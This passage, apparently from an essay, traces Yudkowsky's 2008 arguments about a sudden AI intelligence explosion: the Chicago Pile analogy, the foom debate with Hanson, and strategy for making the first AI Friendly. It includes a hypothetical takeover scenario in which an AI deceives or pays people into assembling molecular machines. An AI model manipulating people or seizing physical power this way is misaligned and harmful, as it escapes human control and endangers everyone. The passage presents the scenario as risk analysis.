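- Since 1.0006¹²⁰⁰ is about 2, the reaction doubled every two minutes.

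Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, in which time it doubled fourteen times, growing by a factor of about 16,000. If it had not needed the delayed neutrons, the same 1,200 generations would have taken about a tenth of a second.

The first lesson Yudkowsky drew was that the speed of AI research is a poor guide to the speed of an AI, just as the years physicists spent on their work were no guide to how fast neutrons would multiply. The second was that a tiny difference can decide the outcome. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in total, counting itself, and the process dies out. If the average is 1.0006, the process can continue indefinitely.

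The process can still be slow when the figure is above 1. At 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles after about 1,155 rounds. That takes nineteen minutes if each round lasts one second, but twenty-two years if each lasts a week because the AI has to train and test every new version. The comparison also assumes the figure stays the same. One uranium atom is as easy to split as the next, but AI developers may find each improvement harder than the last.

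Fermi could also calculate k in advance because he had a good theory of what was happening in the pile. Nobody had such a theory for AI, so the comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible, not that one is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares still use the story. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of their 2025 book, adds that Fermi was safe partly because he kept the reaction weak. If some unknown effect had raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the reaction grew, the reaction would have doubled every few thousandths of a second, far too fast for anyone to throw in the emergency cadmium.

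The chapter gives other reasons to expect a jump. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, with a prefrontal cortex about six times as large, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers while natural selection continued much as before. A project with a promising demonstration might also attract $100 million and buy a thousand times as much computing power. Yudkowsky doubted that this would make an AI anything like a thousand times as intelligent, but he gave this doubt little weight without a calculation to support it.

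Yudkowsky also argued that a fast mind could act quickly in the physical world. He calculated that a brain a million times faster than ours, which he considered physically possible, would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He imagined an AI that worked out how proteins fold, emailed DNA sequences to a laboratory that would make them, and used money or deception to get somebody to mix the vials that arrived by courier. The proteins would form a simple molecular machine that could build better machines. The whole process might take about a week. An AI with this technology could rearrange the solar system, and it could harm people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

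Yudkowsky admitted that this was only a scenario he had thought of, and that such a detailed story risked the conjunction fallacy. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, and nothing like the scenario followed. AlphaFold shows that a much more limited machine could complete a step Yudkowsky had assigned to a superintelligence. It doesn't refute the scenario, because it was a specialized program with no plans of its own.

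Yudkowsky thought people should prepare for a jump even if they weren't sure one would happen. As in his 2001 toll bridge example, he reasoned that a design that stayed safe during a very rapid rise, the worst case, would probably stay safe during a slow one, but not the other way around. This is sensible for the AI's design but less convincing for strategy, because a group that expects a sudden jump may hurry or keep its work secret, and both could do harm if progress turns out to be slow.

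### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. The chapter's Korean translation, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, lists three kinds. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group refuses to cooperate. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most of a large body, such as a parliament, a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task.

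Yudkowsky thought strategies that need everyone to cooperate were unworkable, although people kept proposing them. If twenty laboratories could each build a dangerous AI, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all twenty would hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Strategies that need only a majority sometimes work but take decades. Raising $100 million is hard, he wrote, but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

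For AI, the right strategy depended on what the first powerful machine could do. If it couldn't cause a catastrophe alone, and many Friendly AIs could protect people from a few bad ones, a majoritarian strategy would be enough. Governments could then make researchers publish their safety plans and punish those whose AIs did damage. But if one AI learned to design proteins three days before its nearest rival, and had molecular machines six hours before it, the first AI could stop the second, however close the race had been. Yudkowsky thought this likely, so he concluded that the first AI had to be Friendly. One group could in principle build such an AI, but it would have to succeed on its first attempt and before any less careful group.

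If several groups accept this conclusion, each will believe that it is the careful one and must finish first, so each will have a reason to cut its testing short. The chapter's only answer is the hope that Friendly AI techniques will be ready in time.

Yudkowsky had softened a little on regulation. In 2000 he had wanted supporters to oppose or evade laws on AI. In the 2008 chapter he wrote that he wouldn't argue for limits on supercomputers, but wouldn't put significant effort into fighting them, because the people he trusted wouldn't need such machines. He expected limits to fail eventually because computers were already everywhere, even in watches and dishwashers. It was as if enriched uranium had been powering the world's cars before anyone thought of a chain reaction.

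That comparison holds up less well now in one respect, because the most capable AI systems have needed huge data centres full of specialized chips, which are much easier to find than dishwashers. Yudkowsky relied on this in 2023 when he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. The halt would need nearly every country to cooperate, so it is close to the kind of strategy he had dismissed in 2008.

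Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about enhancing human intelligence. In 1996 he had ranked it above AI as something to work on, but in the chapter he thought AI would probably come first. He compared upgrading a human brain to enlarging a living bird until it was as big and fast as a Boeing 747, without killing it, and thought building the aeroplane would be easier. He held this view tentatively, and said he might switch jobs if somebody found a safer and easier way to enhance people.

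### Hanson's objection

In late 2008, a few months after the book came out, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about sudden jumps in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's institute published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They used "foom" to describe an AI rising suddenly from insignificance to overwhelming power.

Hanson accepted that growth could speed up sharply. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by foraging, every thousand years once they farmed, and every fifteen years once they had industry. Another change on that scale could bring doublings every few weeks. But he doubted that one project would get most of the gains, because new methods spread as people copy products, change jobs and trade. Farmers and industrial nations both overtook their neighbours,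 but in neither case was the advantage confined to a single village.

Hanson illustrated the point with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps them to itself and tells investors that it will eventually take over the world economy. Hanson thought a sensible investor would turn it down. Real companies improve their own tools, but they also depend on thousands of improvements made elsewhere, and a firm that refused to trade would fall behind. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team built excellent tools for its own use in the 1960s but did not take over the economy.

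Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed the most important part, the human brains of his team. An AI that redesigned itself would improve the thing doing the improving. He also doubted that AI projects would trade as Hanson expected. Two companies can buy the same machine, but two AIs with different designs may not be able to use each other's parts, just as a person can't borrow a chimpanzee's memory. He added that chimpanzees did not share the benefit when humans became more intelligent.

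Much depends on whether discoveries leak between laboratories. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable. If capability begins to double every week, six months contain 26 doublings, and the leader is about 67 million times as capable. Hanson's argument requires the gap to shrink as growth speeds up, which might happen if the second laboratory can use its own AIs to copy the first one's discoveries just as quickly. Yudkowsky's argument only requires the gap to stay open for a few weeks.

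As of 2026, events have mostly gone as Hanson described. No single project has left the rest behind. Companies in the United States and China have models of broadly similar ability, and when one makes an advance, others often match it within months. They learn from published papers, from researchers who change employers and from each other's products. Progress has also depended on a great deal of outside money, chips and human writing, which is very unlike a small team working alone.

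Some later developments fit Yudkowsky's views better than Hanson's. Hanson thought a useful AI would need a huge stock of knowledge, and he defended Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering facts by hand. The methods that worked were fairly general and let machines learn from raw text. Ideas and people move between AI companies, but each company usually trains its own system, and they don't buy and sell parts of each other's models. But neither man expected the first widely useful AI to learn mainly by predicting what people would write next.

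All this evidence comes from before the threshold Yudkowsky cared about, because people still do an essential part of AI research. He could say that the reaction in Fermi's pile also levelled off each time until the last. That is a fair defence against the evidence of slow, shared progress, but it also means that rapid progress before the threshold can't count as evidence for a sudden jump. The more useful test is whether the leading laboratory's advantage over the next one grows as AI does more of the research.

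### What the new readers changed

"Creating Friendly AI" required readers to learn terms such as "external reference semantics" and "shaper/anchor semantics". The chapter leaves out these technical concepts and introduces a few phrases, most of them easy to remember. It spends much more space on why the problem exists than on how a programmer might solve it. People who study pandemics or asteroids could follow it without knowing how to write software.

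The examples changed in the same way. Bridges, chips and a nuclear reactor are all dangerous or complicated things that engineers had learned to make reliable, and readers interested in risk would already respect them. Yudkowsky kept some of his old humour in the cheesecakes and the giant insect, but he no longer called other people's fears "just plain silly", as he had in the April 2001 draft.

He also cited far more academic work than in his self-published essays, whose readers he could expect to know Vinge and to have followed the mailing lists. He supported his claims about human nature with evolutionary psychology and anthropology, his claim about arbitrary programs with Rice's proof, and his account of Chicago with Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. These sources best support the claims that are not about AI. For the most important steps, such as the likelihood of a sudden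 jump, he had to rely on his own judgement, as he acknowledged. He wrote that he was unwilling to offer "narrow confidence intervals", whereas in 1996 he had named a year.

Yudkowsky also tried to explain why AI researchers weren't already working on the problem. He went back to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organizers wanted ten men to spend two months on topics including language, creativity and self-improvement, but they didn't mention safety. He thought researchers had become reluctant to discuss human-level machines at all after such promises failed, so anyone who worked on making them safe seemed to be boasting about having one. He cited Russell and Norvig's textbook as an exception because its 2003 edition had a section on the risks.

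Yudkowsky had also dropped his call to hurry. He compared modern civilization to a pen balanced on its tip, which falls faster and faster once it leans a little. A LessWrong thread, *What is the source of this Yudkowsky quote?*, traced the passage to the chapter. He still didn't think humanity could stay in its present state forever, but he now wanted people to understand which way the pen would fall before it fell.

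### The three texts compared

| Subject | 1996 | 2001 | 2008 | Kept, changed or new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of self-improvement | Faster computers speed up research until growth becomes endless | An AI could go from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours | Sharp jumps are likely, but nobody can calculate when or how large | Kept, with the nuclear comparison as a new argument |
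| Unpredictability | Discussing life after the Singularity is futile | What an AI wants depends on its design | People can't foresee a smarter mind's actions but can foresee results if they know its goals | Changed |
| No human motives by default | Superhuman minds would question their goals and look for the right ones | Selfishness and resentment come from evolution, so an AI would lack them | The same view, with support from biology and psychology | New in 2001, then kept |
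| Goal errors | A smarter mind would correct them | Programmers will make mistakes, so the AI must want to help find them | Builders may choose the wrong goal or misunderstand their code, and either error could be fatal | Changed twice |
| Attitude to haste | Reach the Singularity as fast as possible | Build AI soon, and make it Friendly for little extra effort | Solve Friendliness before anyone builds a powerful AI; faster computers make things worse | Reversed |
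| Policy | Spread the idea and avoid federal bans on nanotechnology | Oppose regulation and support careful projects | Make sure the first AI is Friendly; expect little from regulation | Mostly kept, with less hostility to regulation |
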